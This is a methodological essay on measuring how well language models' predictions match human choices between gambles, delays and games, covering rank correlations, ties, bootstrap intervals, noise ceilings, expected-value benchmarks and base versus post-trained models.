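Arbitrary labels can instead create a spurious correlation. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* defines a choice share as the fraction picking a "reference prospect", which can be either of the two gambles. Swapping the reference in every problem doesn't change rho, because it reverses both rankings, but swapping it in only some problems can. Suppose that people and a model both prefer the safer gamble in every problem, with shares between 60% and 90%, but that the strengths of their preferences are unrelated. Counting safer choices gives a rho of about zero.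 If the researcher instead counts choices of whichever gamble came first, and the order was random, about half the shares flip to between 10% and 40%. People and the model then have high shares in the same problems and low shares in the rest, so rho is about 0.75.

Researchers should therefore code the options by a meaningful attribute chosen before they see the answers, such as which gamble has the larger variance, which payment comes later or which split is more generous. The attribute has to suit every comparison they plan to make. If they counted choices of the gamble with the higher expected value, for instance, the expected-value rule would get the same score on every question, so nothing could be correlated with it.

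Even with sensible coding, some correlations may be undefined, and researchers have to decide how to report them. Jackson and colleagues also gave five models personality traits at levels from 1 to 5, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", and computed the rank correlation between the level and the model's choices. Where the choices did not vary, they reported a correlation of zero without an error bar. That is reasonable for their purpose, because a trait that never changes a choice has no effect. In a comparison with people, reporting zero would be misleading, because under majority coding Model C would get the same score as a model whose answers had nothing to do with people's.

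Leaving out undefined correlations can also mislead. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studied programs that score machine translations. Researchers often judge these programs by averaging correlations over many small groups of translations, normally omitting groups where the correlation is undefined. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one program's scores into a few broad bands, the correlation became undefined in many of the difficult groups, and the average over the rest rose substantially. The same could happen to a researcher who computes rho separately for each type of gamble and averages the results. The researcher should at least report how many correlations were undefined.

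### Pearson's r and Kendall's tau

The two main alternatives to rho are Pearson's r, which uses the shares themselves, and Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of problems. A pair is concordant if people and the model rank the two problems in the same order, and discordant if they rank them in opposite orders. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

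Eight problems make 28 pairs. Model A puts 27 of them in the human order and one in the reverse order, so tau is (27 − 1)/28 = 0.929. Model B puts 17 in the human order and 11 in the reverse, for a tau of 0.214. Tau is easier to explain than rho because it converts directly to the proportion of pairs in the human order, here 96% and 61%. It also tends to be smaller than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study shouldn't be compared with a rho from another.

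The choice of measure matters more when there are ties. The version of tau just described, tau-a, counts a tied pair as neither right nor wrong. Tau-b partly adjusts for ties, and a related measure, gamma, ignores tied pairs altogether.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.976 | 0.333 | 0.873 |
| Pearson's r | 0.930 | 0.310 | 0.854 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.929 | 0.214 | 0.571 |
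| Kendall's tau-b | 0.929 | 0.214 | 0.756 |
| Gamma | 0.929 | 0.214 | 1.000 |
| Mean squared error | 0.062 | 0.041 | 0.116 |

Gamma ranks Model C above Model A, even though Model C doesn't distinguish a gamble that 82% of people took from one that 55% took. This makes gamma a poor choice for comparing models that differ in how much their answers vary.

Rho has a milder form of the same fault. A Model D that divided the problems into the same two groups of four as Model C, but ranked the problems within each group at random, would have an average rho of 0.762. Model C's rho is 0.873, and it is higher only because Model C leaves the problems within each group tied. Tau-a is 0.571 for Model C and would average 0.571 for Model D. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend tau-a for this reason in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. They work in neuroscience, where researchers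 compare computational models with brain activity and some of the models predict many ties. Rho, r and tau-b are all more likely than tau-a to score a simplified model with ties above the true one.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) suggests a version of rho, called rho-a, that is faster to compute than tau-a. Rho-a equals the average rho from breaking the ties at random. For Model C it is 0.762, the same as Model D's average.

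Deutsch and colleagues object that none of the standard versions of tau rewards a model for correctly predicting a tie. They propose measuring the proportion of all pairs that a model orders or ties correctly. This makes sense for translations, where two flawless translations are equally good. It is less useful for choice shares, because when 9 people out of 15 take each of two gambles, the tie is probably an accident of the small sample.

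Pearson's r is the right measure if the sizes of the differences matter. It is high when a model's shares lie close to a rising straight line when plotted against the human ones, and it is lower than rho for Model A because that model's shares bunch up near 0 and 1. Pohle and colleagues point out that r changes when the data are transformed in a way that preserves their order, so a change of temperature can alter r even when it leaves rho unchanged. A single extreme value can also dominate r. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which adding one distant point raises r to 0.99 while tau is only 0.82. Extreme values are less of a worry for choice shares, which can't go below 0 or above 1, than for amounts of money.

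Rho is a sensible default for most comparisons of choice shares, with tau-a or rho-a as a check if the model's answers contain many ties. Researchers who also care about the sizes of the differences can add r, and those who care about the actual percentages also need the mean squared error.

### Confidence intervals

A correlation from a limited set of problems and people is an estimate. Researchers usually measure its uncertainty with the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data. To resample problems, they draw n problems at random from the original n, allowing repeats and keeping each problem's human and model shares together. They compute rho for this new set, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

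The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of problems. Model A's only mistake is the order of problems 2 and 3, and 59% of resamples of the eight problems omit at least one of them. Rho is 1 in all of these resamples, so most of the resampled values are higher than the original estimate. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) tested several kinds of bootstrap interval for rho on simulated counts. With samples of ten and true correlations of 0.5 or less, nearly all the methods gave 95% intervals with an average width above 1. Samples had to be 50 or larger for the intervals to contain the true value about as often as they should.

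A quick alternative is to approximate the interval by converting rho to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) (the Fisher transformation), adding and subtracting 1.96 × 1.03/√(n − 3), and converting the two results back. This gives an interval of −0.50 to 0.85 for Model B and 0.86 to just under 1 for Model A. For a rho of 0.5, the interval is about 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000 problems and 0.485 to 0.515 with 10,000. Pohle and colleagues warn that approximations of this type assume normally distributed data and can be inaccurate. They derive formulas that remain valid with ties and provide them as a package for the statistical program R. R's basic correlation test gives an interval only for Pearson's r.

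Resampling problems shows how much rho might change with other problems of the same kind. The result is meaningful if the problems are a random sample from some larger set, as in TextualChoices-1K, but much less so if the experimenter picked a handful to make a point. Variants of one gamble, such as the same payoffs in a different order, should stay together in the resampling because they aren't independent evidence.

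To estimate how much rho might change with other people, the researcher resamples respondents and recalculates the human shares. If the same people answered every problem, each person's answers should stay together. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* uses a simpler method, drawing 1,000 artificial datasets in which each answer is drawn independently at the observed choice rate. This accounts for chance in the answers but not for the choice of problems, and the study has only three basic pairs of gambles. Resampling respondents also adds noise to already noisy shares, which tends to lower rho. An interval centered on the original estimate, with its width based on the spread of the resampled values, is therefore better than one taken from their middle 95%.

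A researcher who wants to generalise to new people and new problems might resample both at once. Schütt and colleagues show that this overstates the uncertainty. The variance of the result has a part due to the people, a part due to the problems, and a part due to noise in individual answers. The noise affects the results when either people or problems are resampled, and resampling both counts it three times. Their correction combines three bootstraps:

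corrected variance = 2 × (variance from resampling people + variance from resampling problems) − variance from resampling both

Suppose the three variances are 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0011. The corrected variance is 2 × (0.0003 + 0.0006) − 0.0011 = 0.0007, which gives a margin of error of ±0.052. Resampling both without the correction gives ±0.065.

The formula is meant for experiments in which everyone answers every problem. In TextualChoices-1K, different problems have almost entirely different respondents. Resampling the problems alone is then nearly sufficient, because each problem's result already includes its own sampling noise. It also includes the noise in the model's replies if the researcher queried the model separately for each problem.

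Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their correlations, because the models can differ reliably even if their separate intervals overlap. Both models are tested on the same problems and compared with the same human answers, so an unusual set of problems may raise or lower both correlations together. The researcher should therefore compute both correlations on each resampled set of problems and record the difference. With few problems, this test can still miss real differences. *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) found that the paired bootstrap for Kendall's tau became too conservative in small samples and when the two predictors shared much of their information, as two language models with similar training probably would.

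## Judging whether a correlation is high

A precise correlation can still be hard to interpret. A model's rho with people may be 0.61, but a one-line rule might score 0.60 on the same problems, and noise in the human data might keep even a perfect model near 0.90. Researchers therefore need a lower benchmark, the score of a simple rule, and an upper benchmark, the best score any model could be expected to reach. Liu and colleagues reported a rho of 0.61 for GPT-4o, and their results show how much both matter.

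### Liu and colleagues' results on choices13k

The five models tested date from 2024 and have long been superseded. The table gives the results from asking them which gamble "a person" would choose. Answers are labeled "reasoned" if they came from chain-of-thought prompting and "direct" otherwise.

| Model | Answers | Rho with people | Mean squared error | Correlation with expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
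| Llama-3-8B | Direct | 0.38 | 0.128 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reasoned | 0.46 | 0.197 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | Direct | 0.53 | 0.114 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B | Reasoned | 0.62 | 0.163 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Direct | 0.60 | 0.137 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Reasoned | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 0.48 | 0.199 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoned | 0.61 | 0.164 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Reasoned | 0.58 | 0.171 | 0.76 |

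Reasoning brought every model's ranking somewhat closer to the human one and much closer to the expected-value rule. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models assume people are more rational than they are. The other two prompts gave similar results. With reasoning, the two OpenAI models had correlations of 0.58 to 0.62 with people's choices and 0.85 to 0.93 with the rule.

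GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers did not closely match either people's choices or the rule. To explain them, the team fitted 18 theories of choice. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually weighs outcomes by their probabilities but sometimes ignores the probabilities, as if a 5% chance of a prize were as good as a 95% chance.

A few figures in the paper's appendix look like copying errors. The three results for GPT-4o's direct answers in percentages match those for Llama-3-70B's reasoned answers in the table above to four decimal places. GPT-4o's correlation with the expected-value rule, for reasoned answers at a temperature of zero, is 0.54 in another table but 0.94 in the main results. Neither discrepancy affects the main results.

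### Why the squared error rose

For Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning improved rho but increased the squared error, probably because the models gave fewer replies per problem. Their direct predictions were shares of many replies, but each reasoned prediction came from a single reply and so had to be 0 or 1. A prediction of 1 is far off when 60% of people take the gamble. GPT-4o gave one reply per problem both with and without reasoning, and its squared error fell from 0.199 to 0.164 with reasoning.

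All-or-nothing predictions had much larger errors than probabilistic ones on another set of gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) tested two versions of prospect theory on 48 problems. The version that predicted the same choice from everybody had a squared error of 0.141, seven times the 0.020 of the version that predicted choice probabilities.

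The published figures also allow an estimate of how well a constant guess would have done. GPT-4o's reasoned answers are all 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is about 0.5. Given the model's Pearson correlation of 0.616 and squared error of 0.164, the formula that splits squared error into parts yields a standard deviation of about 0.22 for the human shares. Answering 50% on every problem would then have given a squared error of about 0.22² ≈ 0.05.

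Every model did worse than that with every prompt. The lowest error in the study was 0.092, for Llama-3-8B choosing directly for itself, and its rho was only 0.40. The models' answers contained information about which gambles people prefer, but anyone using them as forecasts of percentages, without first rescaling them on human data, would have done better to ignore them.

### The expected-value rule as a lower benchmark

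GPT-4o's correlation of 0.61 is probably not on the same scale as the 0.48 between people and the expected-value rule, so the apparent gap between them may be misleading.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.4835 and a squared error of 0.2580 between people and the rule. These fit the equation r = 1 − 2 × error almost exactly, since 1 − 2 × 0.2580 = 0.484. The equation holds when both series contain only zeros and ones, split about evenly. The rule's answers are zeros and ones by definition, but human choice shares are not. With a standard deviation of 0.22 for the human shares and a correlation of 0.48, the error should have been about 0.19. An error of 0.258 requires a standard deviation of 0.50, the maximum for numbers between 0 and 1, which occurs only if half of them are 0 and half are 1.

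The team apparently replaced each human share with the majority's choice before comparing people with the rule, but kept the shares when comparing people with the models. This is an inference, because neither the paper nor its appendix describes the step. If it is right, the majority's choice matched the rule in 74% of the problems. The main conclusion still holds, because GPT-4o's reasoned answers are also zeros and ones, so its correlation of 0.94 with the rule can fairly be compared with the human 0.48.

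The models' scores with people can't be validly compared with 0.48. Judging them requires the correlation between the rule and the actual human shares, which the paper doesn't report. GPT-4o's reasoned answers allow a good estimate, because they differ from the rule in only about 3% of the problems and score 0.61 with people. The rule itself must therefore score about 0.6, and between 0.57 and 0.66 if people's choices in those few problems were typical.

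A separate analysis by Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, supports this estimate. They predicted the human shares in all of choices13k from the difference in expected value between the two gambles. This explained 40.2% of the variance, or a correlation of about 0.63. The difference in expected value alone therefore matches people's choices about as well as GPT-4o did with reasoning.

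### What a model adds to the rule

A model can have the same correlation with people as the rule and still be useful, if it is right about different problems. The partial correlation measures this. It is the correlation that remains between the model and people once the part that each shares with the rule has been removed:

partial correlation = (r_mp − r_mr × r_pr) / √[(1 − r_mr²)(1 − r_pr²)]

Here r_mp is the correlation between model and people, r_mr between model and rule, and r_pr between people and rule. If r_pr is 0.6, GPT-4o's reasoned answers have a partial correlation of 0.17. Because these answers are so close to the rule, the partial correlation is sensitive to r_pr, falling to about −0.05 if r_pr is 0.66 and rising to about 0.27 if it is 0.57. Using the published r_pr of 0.48 would have given 0.54, wrongly suggesting that GPT-4o's answers captured a lot about people that the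 rule didn't.

GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers do much better on this measure. Their rho with people is 0.60, about the same as the rule's, but their correlation with the rule is only 0.41. Their partial correlation is 0.49 across the whole range of estimates for r_pr. A weighted average of these answers and the rule would correlate with people at about 0.72, well above either alone. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned, its rho rose to 0.64 but its partial correlation fell to 0.28. A researcher who already had the rule would have learned more from the direct answers, despite their lower rho.

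The test in which GPT-4o predicted a monkey's choices is consistent with this. With reasoning, its predictions for the six human profiles had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with the rule, so the rule alone would have matched people about as well as those predictions did. Its predictions for the monkey had a lower correlation with the rule, 0.87, and they matched people better because they departed from it, even though GPT-4o did so for the wrong reason.

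### Models fitted to human choices

Zhu and colleagues also give higher benchmarks from models they fitted to the human answers, including prospect theory and a small neural network that predicted the share directly from the payoffs and probabilities.

A third started from Arithmetic-GPT, a tiny language model that the researchers trained on a million calculations of the kind used to work out expected values. Its training data included no text or human choices. The researchers fed it the arithmetic for each gamble and used a regression to predict human choices from its embeddings (internal numerical representations).

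Each correlation in the table is the square root of the proportion of variance explained. The correlations for the expected-value difference and Arithmetic-GPT are approximate because the team adjusted the variance explained in those two cases for the number of predictors.

| Predictor | All of choices13k | Problems without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B's own choices | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Difference in expected value | 0.63 | 0.56 |
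| Prospect theory | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Arithmetic-GPT with regression | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The column for all of choices13k is the better comparison for Liu and colleagues' results, because they used about three-quarters of those problems and none of the problems without feedback. On this evidence, a correlation of 0.61 is a little below prospect theory's and far below what a flexible model can achieve.

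The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, which predicted the answers without being fitted to them. The fitted models were also tested on the same problems they had learned from. When Zhu and colleagues tested the neural network on problems it hadn't seen, its correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.79, and Arithmetic-GPT's fell from 0.84 to 0.76. The table's highest figures are therefore too optimistic as targets.

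Llama-3-70B scored quite differently in the two studies. Zhu and colleagues asked it to choose for itself and used the probability it assigned to its answer, which gave a correlation of 0.38. Liu and colleagues got 0.45 when they asked for its own choice and 0.53 when they asked what a person would choose. The studies used different problems, which may explain some of the gap, but a model's score clearly also depends on how the researcher asks.

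The benchmarks for delay problems vary even more. Zhu and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting, a standard theory in which a payment loses value quickly over the first days of waiting and more slowly after that. Its correlation with people's choices was 0.73 in one dataset and 0.60 in another. A neural network reached 0.78 in the first and 0.97 in the second. A language model that scored 0.75 would be close to the best available predictor in the first dataset and far below it in the second.

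A neural network may not be the best predictor either. Plonsky and colleagues ran an open competition to predict choices between gambles, in which 20 teams or individuals submitted models. The winner combined machine learning with a psychological theory called BEAST, and the only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th. Plonsky and colleagues later reported that the hybrid also outperforms deep learning on large datasets.

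### Scales between the benchmarks

A researcher can combine the lower and upper benchmarks into one number. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) proposes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) applies this measure to how people judge and produce random sequences, where the best behavioural models achieved at most 15% of the possible improvement. If the baseline for choices13k is a constant guess and the neural network's error is taken as the lowest achievable, prospect theory has a completeness of 45.6/73.8 = 62% and the expected-value difference 54%. Llama-3-70B's own choices have a completeness of 20% after rescaling. Without rescaling, all of Liu and colleagues' models would have negative completeness, since their errors were larger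 than the constant guess's.

Plonsky and colleagues use a scale that is easier to picture, the equivalent number of observations. This is how many people a researcher would have to ask before the average of their choices predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The competition's winner scored about 24. On the subset of problems without feedback or hidden probabilities, BEAST scored 15, prospect theory with choice probabilities 7, and all-or-nothing prospect theory just under 1.

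The scale converts the squared error into a number of people, which in those results is roughly 0.14 divided by the error. If the same conversion held for choices13k, GPT-4o's reasoned answers, with an error of 0.164, would be equivalent to less than one person. As with the squared error, exaggerated predictions worsen a model's score on this scale even if its ranking is good, so the scale can't replace rho.

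### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with a given set of human data, whose shares are noisy because they come from small samples.

Whether a correlation is high depends on the reliability of the human shares, which is the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences between problems. A perfect model's correlation with the observed shares equals the square root of the reliability. In choices13k, the observed shares have a variance of about 0.22² = 0.048. If 15 people each answered a problem five times, and each person's answers had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, sampling noise would account for about 0.008 of that variance. The reliability would then be 0.040/0.048 = 0.83, and a perfect model's correlation would be √0.83 = 0.91.

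This is a rough estimate. The ceiling would be 0.97 if a person's repeated answers were independent, and about 0.84 if everyone gave the same answer all five times. In all of these cases, the ceiling is too high for noise in the human data to explain why the language models scored only about 0.6.

A researcher who has the individual answers can estimate reliability directly. The usual method is to divide the respondents to each problem into two halves at random, calculate the shares in each half, and correlate the two sets of shares. This correlation, r, is the reliability of a half-sized sample. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the full sample, 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that. Because r depends partly on how the respondents happen to be divided, researchers commonly average over many random splits, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators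 for Brain Scores* (2026) describes.

Unequal numbers of respondents, as in choices13k, complicate the calculation. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models with human ratings, dealt with a similar imbalance by repeatedly drawing eight ratings per item and calculating the reliability of their average. The resulting ceilings agreed with those from the split-half method to within 0.005. Because these ceilings apply to the smaller samples, the researcher has to compute the model's correlation on those samples too.

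The highest correlation a model can reach also depends on whether its predictions are compared with choice shares or single decisions. In the bargaining and other multi-round games that Shapira and colleagues studied, every conversation is different, so they correlated the model's probabilities with individual decisions coded as 0 or 1. For one-shot games and lotteries, they used choice shares.

The ceiling for single decisions is much lower. If the true shares average 50% and have a standard deviation of 0.20, as the estimate for choices13k implies, a perfect model's correlation with single decisions would be 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. A score of 0.35 would then be excellent for single decisions but poor for shares, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable.

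### Matching a person and matching the ceiling

The noise ceiling can be much higher than the score a typical person would get. A study of speaking tests, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), compares the two for ratings of fluency. The consensus of 80 raters was so reliable that a perfect scoring program could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with it. A single trained rater reached 0.62. A program that scored 0.70 would therefore do better than one human rater but still be far below the ceiling.

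The difference also matters for groups. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, compared neural networks with people on visual memory tasks, using 20 participants per task. When they split the participants into two groups of ten, the groups' average responses correlated at 0.787. They present this as the ceiling and report that their best models reached 64% of it.

But 0.787 is how well one noisy group of ten people predicts another. A model with no noise of its own could reach √0.787 = 0.89, and the same models would be at 57% of that limit. A model can exceed the agreement between two human groups because it avoids the sampling noise that a second group of people would add.

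### Correcting for noise

Instead of showing a ceiling beside the result, a researcher can divide the noise out. Bai and colleagues give the standard formula:

corrected ρ(m,h) = ρ(m,h) / √[ρ(m,m) × ρ(h,h)]

ρ(m,h) is the observed correlation between model and humans, and ρ(m,m) and ρ(h,h) are the reliabilities of each. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.61, two halves of the human sample have a correlation of 0.70, and two halves of the model's replies have a correlation of 0.90. If the 0.61 comes from the full samples, the reliabilities need the Spearman-Brown adjustment first. They become 1.4/1.7 = 0.82 and 1.8/1.9 = 0.95, and the corrected correlation is 0.61/√(0.82 × 0.95) = 0.69.

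Without the adjustment, the formula would give 0.61/√(0.70 × 0.90) = 0.77, which makes the model look better than it is. Bai and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem by correlating half of the model's responses with half of the human ones, so that every correlation in the formula is based on half-sized samples.

Correcting for the model's noise estimates what the correlation would be with unlimited replies, which is relevant for a researcher studying the model's underlying tendencies. Someone who will rely on a single reply will be affected by the noise and should leave ρ(m,m) out. Researchers can also usually collect more replies from a language model instead of correcting for having too few. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures a different kind of model noise by training ten copies of each image model and correlating their predictions,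 but few researchers could afford to do this with a large language model.

Corrected correlations have their own weaknesses. Low reliabilities are hard to estimate precisely, and an estimate that is too low can push the corrected correlation above 1. The formula also assumes that the noise in the human data is unrelated to the noise in the model's data, and it is exact for Pearson's r but only approximate for rho. Bai and colleagues report only uncorrected correlations. For economic choices too, a sensible default is to report uncorrected correlations, with the ceiling beside them.

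The formula can also be used in reverse to check whether noise could explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines how irrelevant text in a prompt changes models' answers to exam questions, and finds almost no correlation between which questions are affected in one model and in another. The measurements were noisy, but on one benchmark a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise alone could not have hidden a correlation of that size.

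### A correlation of 0.97

In a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o reached a rho of 0.97 with people. The experiment used 47 choices that an imaginary person had made between bags of candy, always taking a bag that contained a particular candy, X. In the original experiment, by Jern and others in 2017, people ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. Someone who takes X alone over a bag with three other candies probably likes it a lot, but someone who takes a bag with X and three other candies over an empty-looking alternative may have wanted the others.

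GPT-4-Turbo couldn't rank 47 choices at once, so the team had the models compare all 1,081 pairs and ranked each choice by how many comparisons it won. They repeated the test with electric shocks in place of candies, so that every item was something to avoid.

| Rho with people's rankings | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answers | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, reasoned answers | 0.97 | 0.87 |
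| Best rational model | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The rational models assume that people tend to choose what they value most, and so infer from a choice what the person probably values. They match the human rankings even better than GPT-4o does, so the 0.97, like the 0.61 for gambles, is about what a rational formula achieves. The 0.97 is higher because people reason almost exactly like the formula when they interpret somebody else's choices, but often depart from expected value when they make their own.

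One result suggests that GPT-4o did more than follow the formula. In the shock version, its rho was 0.87 with people but only 0.74 with the best rational model. The partial correlation is about 0.7, so GPT-4o seems to share some human habits of inference that the formula lacks. This is uncertain with only 47 choices, and because the result concerns judgments about other people, it doesn't show that GPT-4o would choose as people do.

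### Newer models and other problems

More recent models follow the expected-value rule more closely, though they were tested on different problems. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took 99.2% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure amount and 2.6% of those with a lower one. The older GPT-4o-mini took 82.9% and 53.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious than GPT-5.2 and turned down about one in six favourable gambles.

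A model that follows expected value this closely must correlate with people about as well as expected value itself does. The result then depends almost entirely on which gambles the researcher chose, and the model will appear human-like only if people mostly follow expected value on those gambles.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* is an example of the second kind, since the expected-value rule had a Pearson correlation of only 0.14 with people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the rule and matched people poorly. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. That is lower than GPT-4o's 0.61 on choices13k, but by this standard it is more impressive, because it is three times the rule's score on the same problems, while GPT-4o's score barely matched the rule's.

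Newer models do not always match people better. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people six classic decision problems through a chatbot. The problems tested whether people's choices changed with the wording or with which option was already in place. They then asked models to predict each person's decisions from demographic details and the earlier conversation. GPT-4 family models predicted the decisions more accurately than the newer GPT-5 and reproduced the human biases more faithfully.

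Six problems are too few for a rank correlation to settle such a comparison. They can be ranked in only 720 ways, and 37 of these rankings have a rho of 0.77 or higher with the human ranking. A model whose ranking was unrelated to people's would score that well about one time in 20, so if several models were compared, one such result would not be surprising.

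## How training changes the match with human choices

A newer model differs from an older one in size, training text and much else, so comparing the two can't show which change made the choices more or less human. Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version is more informative. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters approve of. Nearly all research on simulated human choices uses post-trained models, because they are easier to get and to prompt.

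Shapira and colleagues made this comparison for 120 pairs of models from 23 families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The largest model has 72 billion parameters. Developers of the leading commercial models don't release base versions, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the test on their models.

### Games with many rounds

The human data are 10,050 decisions from four kinds of game. In the bargaining game, people accept or reject proposals for dividing a shrinking sum. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale recommends a product, and the human buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to believe the recommendations. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The fourth kind is two classic games, each played for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if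 both do. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. People played against language models or against moves prepared with one, although they didn't know this for certain.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the conversation so far and the beginning of an answer, and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words. If "accept" has a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 60%. They correlated these predictions with what people did, and in each comparison counted the model with the higher correlation as the better match.

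| Game | Human decisions | Wins, base to post-trained | Same, keeping pairs with low correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 to 4 | 86 to 6 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 to 4 | 35 to 17 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 to 1 | 64 to 7 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 to 13 | 99 to 20 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 to 22 | 284 to 50 |

Base models correlated more strongly with human choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining, 0.43 in negotiation and 0.11 in the matrix games. All three gaps were smaller for models under 3 billion parameters, so small models don't account for the result.

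Shapira and colleagues give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰, which overstates the evidence because it treats the comparisons as independent. Every pair was tested on the same human decisions, some models appear in two pairs, and 32 of the 120 pairs are versions of Qwen. Counting families is a cruder test, but it still gives good evidence. Base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which would happen by chance once in 128 times if each family were equally likely to favor either kind of model.

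### Pearson's r with yes-or-no decisions

The correlation in this study is Pearson's r, not Spearman's rho, and in the long games one of the two series contains only zeros and ones. This puts overconfident models at a disadvantage even if they rank the decisions correctly.

Suppose a bargaining game has four equally common kinds of offer, which people accept 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the individual decisions. A model that predicts 1%, 2%, 3% and 99% puts the offers in the same order, but its Pearson correlation is only 0.35. Rho is 0.45 for both models. Post-training tends to make models' answers more extreme, so base models may win some comparisons because their probabilities are better spread, not because their ordering is better.

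Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because exaggerating a correct ordering lowers the correlation but never makes it negative. In bargaining, many post-trained models had correlations near or below zero. Llama-3-70B's correlation fell from 0.35 before post-training to −0.36 after it, so it tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

The highest correlations were 0.45 in bargaining and 0.51 in the matrix games. These may be better than they look, because the noise ceiling is much lower for single decisions than for choice shares.

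### The filters and the prompt format

Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, and pairs in which both models had correlations below 0.3. The second filter has a sensible purpose, because a win of 0.05 over 0.02 means very little, but it also makes the result look more lopsided. Base models won the comparisons it removed by only 71 to 28. In persuasion, it removed 13 of the post-trained models' 17 wins and only 3 of the base models' 35. With neither filter, base models win 380 to 100 overall, so "nearly four to one" is a more cautious summary than the paper's "nearly 10:1".

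Prompt format could also have explained the base models' advantage, because they received plain text while the post-trained models received the chat markup they were trained on. But the base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat markup. The format therefore affects the size of the advantage but doesn't create it. Rewording the prompt made even less difference. Across ten versions tested in bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons, including when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do or described the player as selfish or emotional.

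A practical drawback of base models is their sensitivity to how the prompt ends. The probability they gave to valid answers was about 90% when the prompt ended with a partly completed form, but below 10% when it ended with a loose cue such as "Answer:".

### Why post-training might pull predictions away from people

Shapira and colleagues think post-training shifts a model's predictions from how people act towards how people should act. Raters reward answers that are fair, cooperative and sensible, but people in long games also bluff and retaliate. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the post-trained probability of an answer x is

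p_post(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for the answer and β controls how closely the model must stay to the base version. With two options, post-training multiplies the odds of accepting by exp((r_accept − r_reject)/β). If accepting earns an extra reward equal to β, the odds rise by a factor of 2.72. A predicted acceptance rate of 60% becomes 80%, and 30% becomes 54%.

A uniform push of this kind doesn't change the order of the decisions, so it can't reduce rho. To do that, the reward has to favour different options in different situations. Suppose the base model predicts a 30% chance that an insulting offer is accepted and a 50% chance for an ordinary one. If raters prefer calm acceptance of insulting offers but have no view about ordinary ones, post-training raises the first prediction to 54% and leaves the second at 50%, which puts the two offers in the wrong order.

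On this account, post-trained models should do better than base models where people behave much as theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues tested this on 2,416 games that people played only once, and post-trained models beat base models in 57 of 71 comparisons (4.1 to 1). People's choices in these games had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the standard theoretical solution, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions. On choices between lotteries, post-trained models won 62 of 90 comparisons (2.2 to 1).

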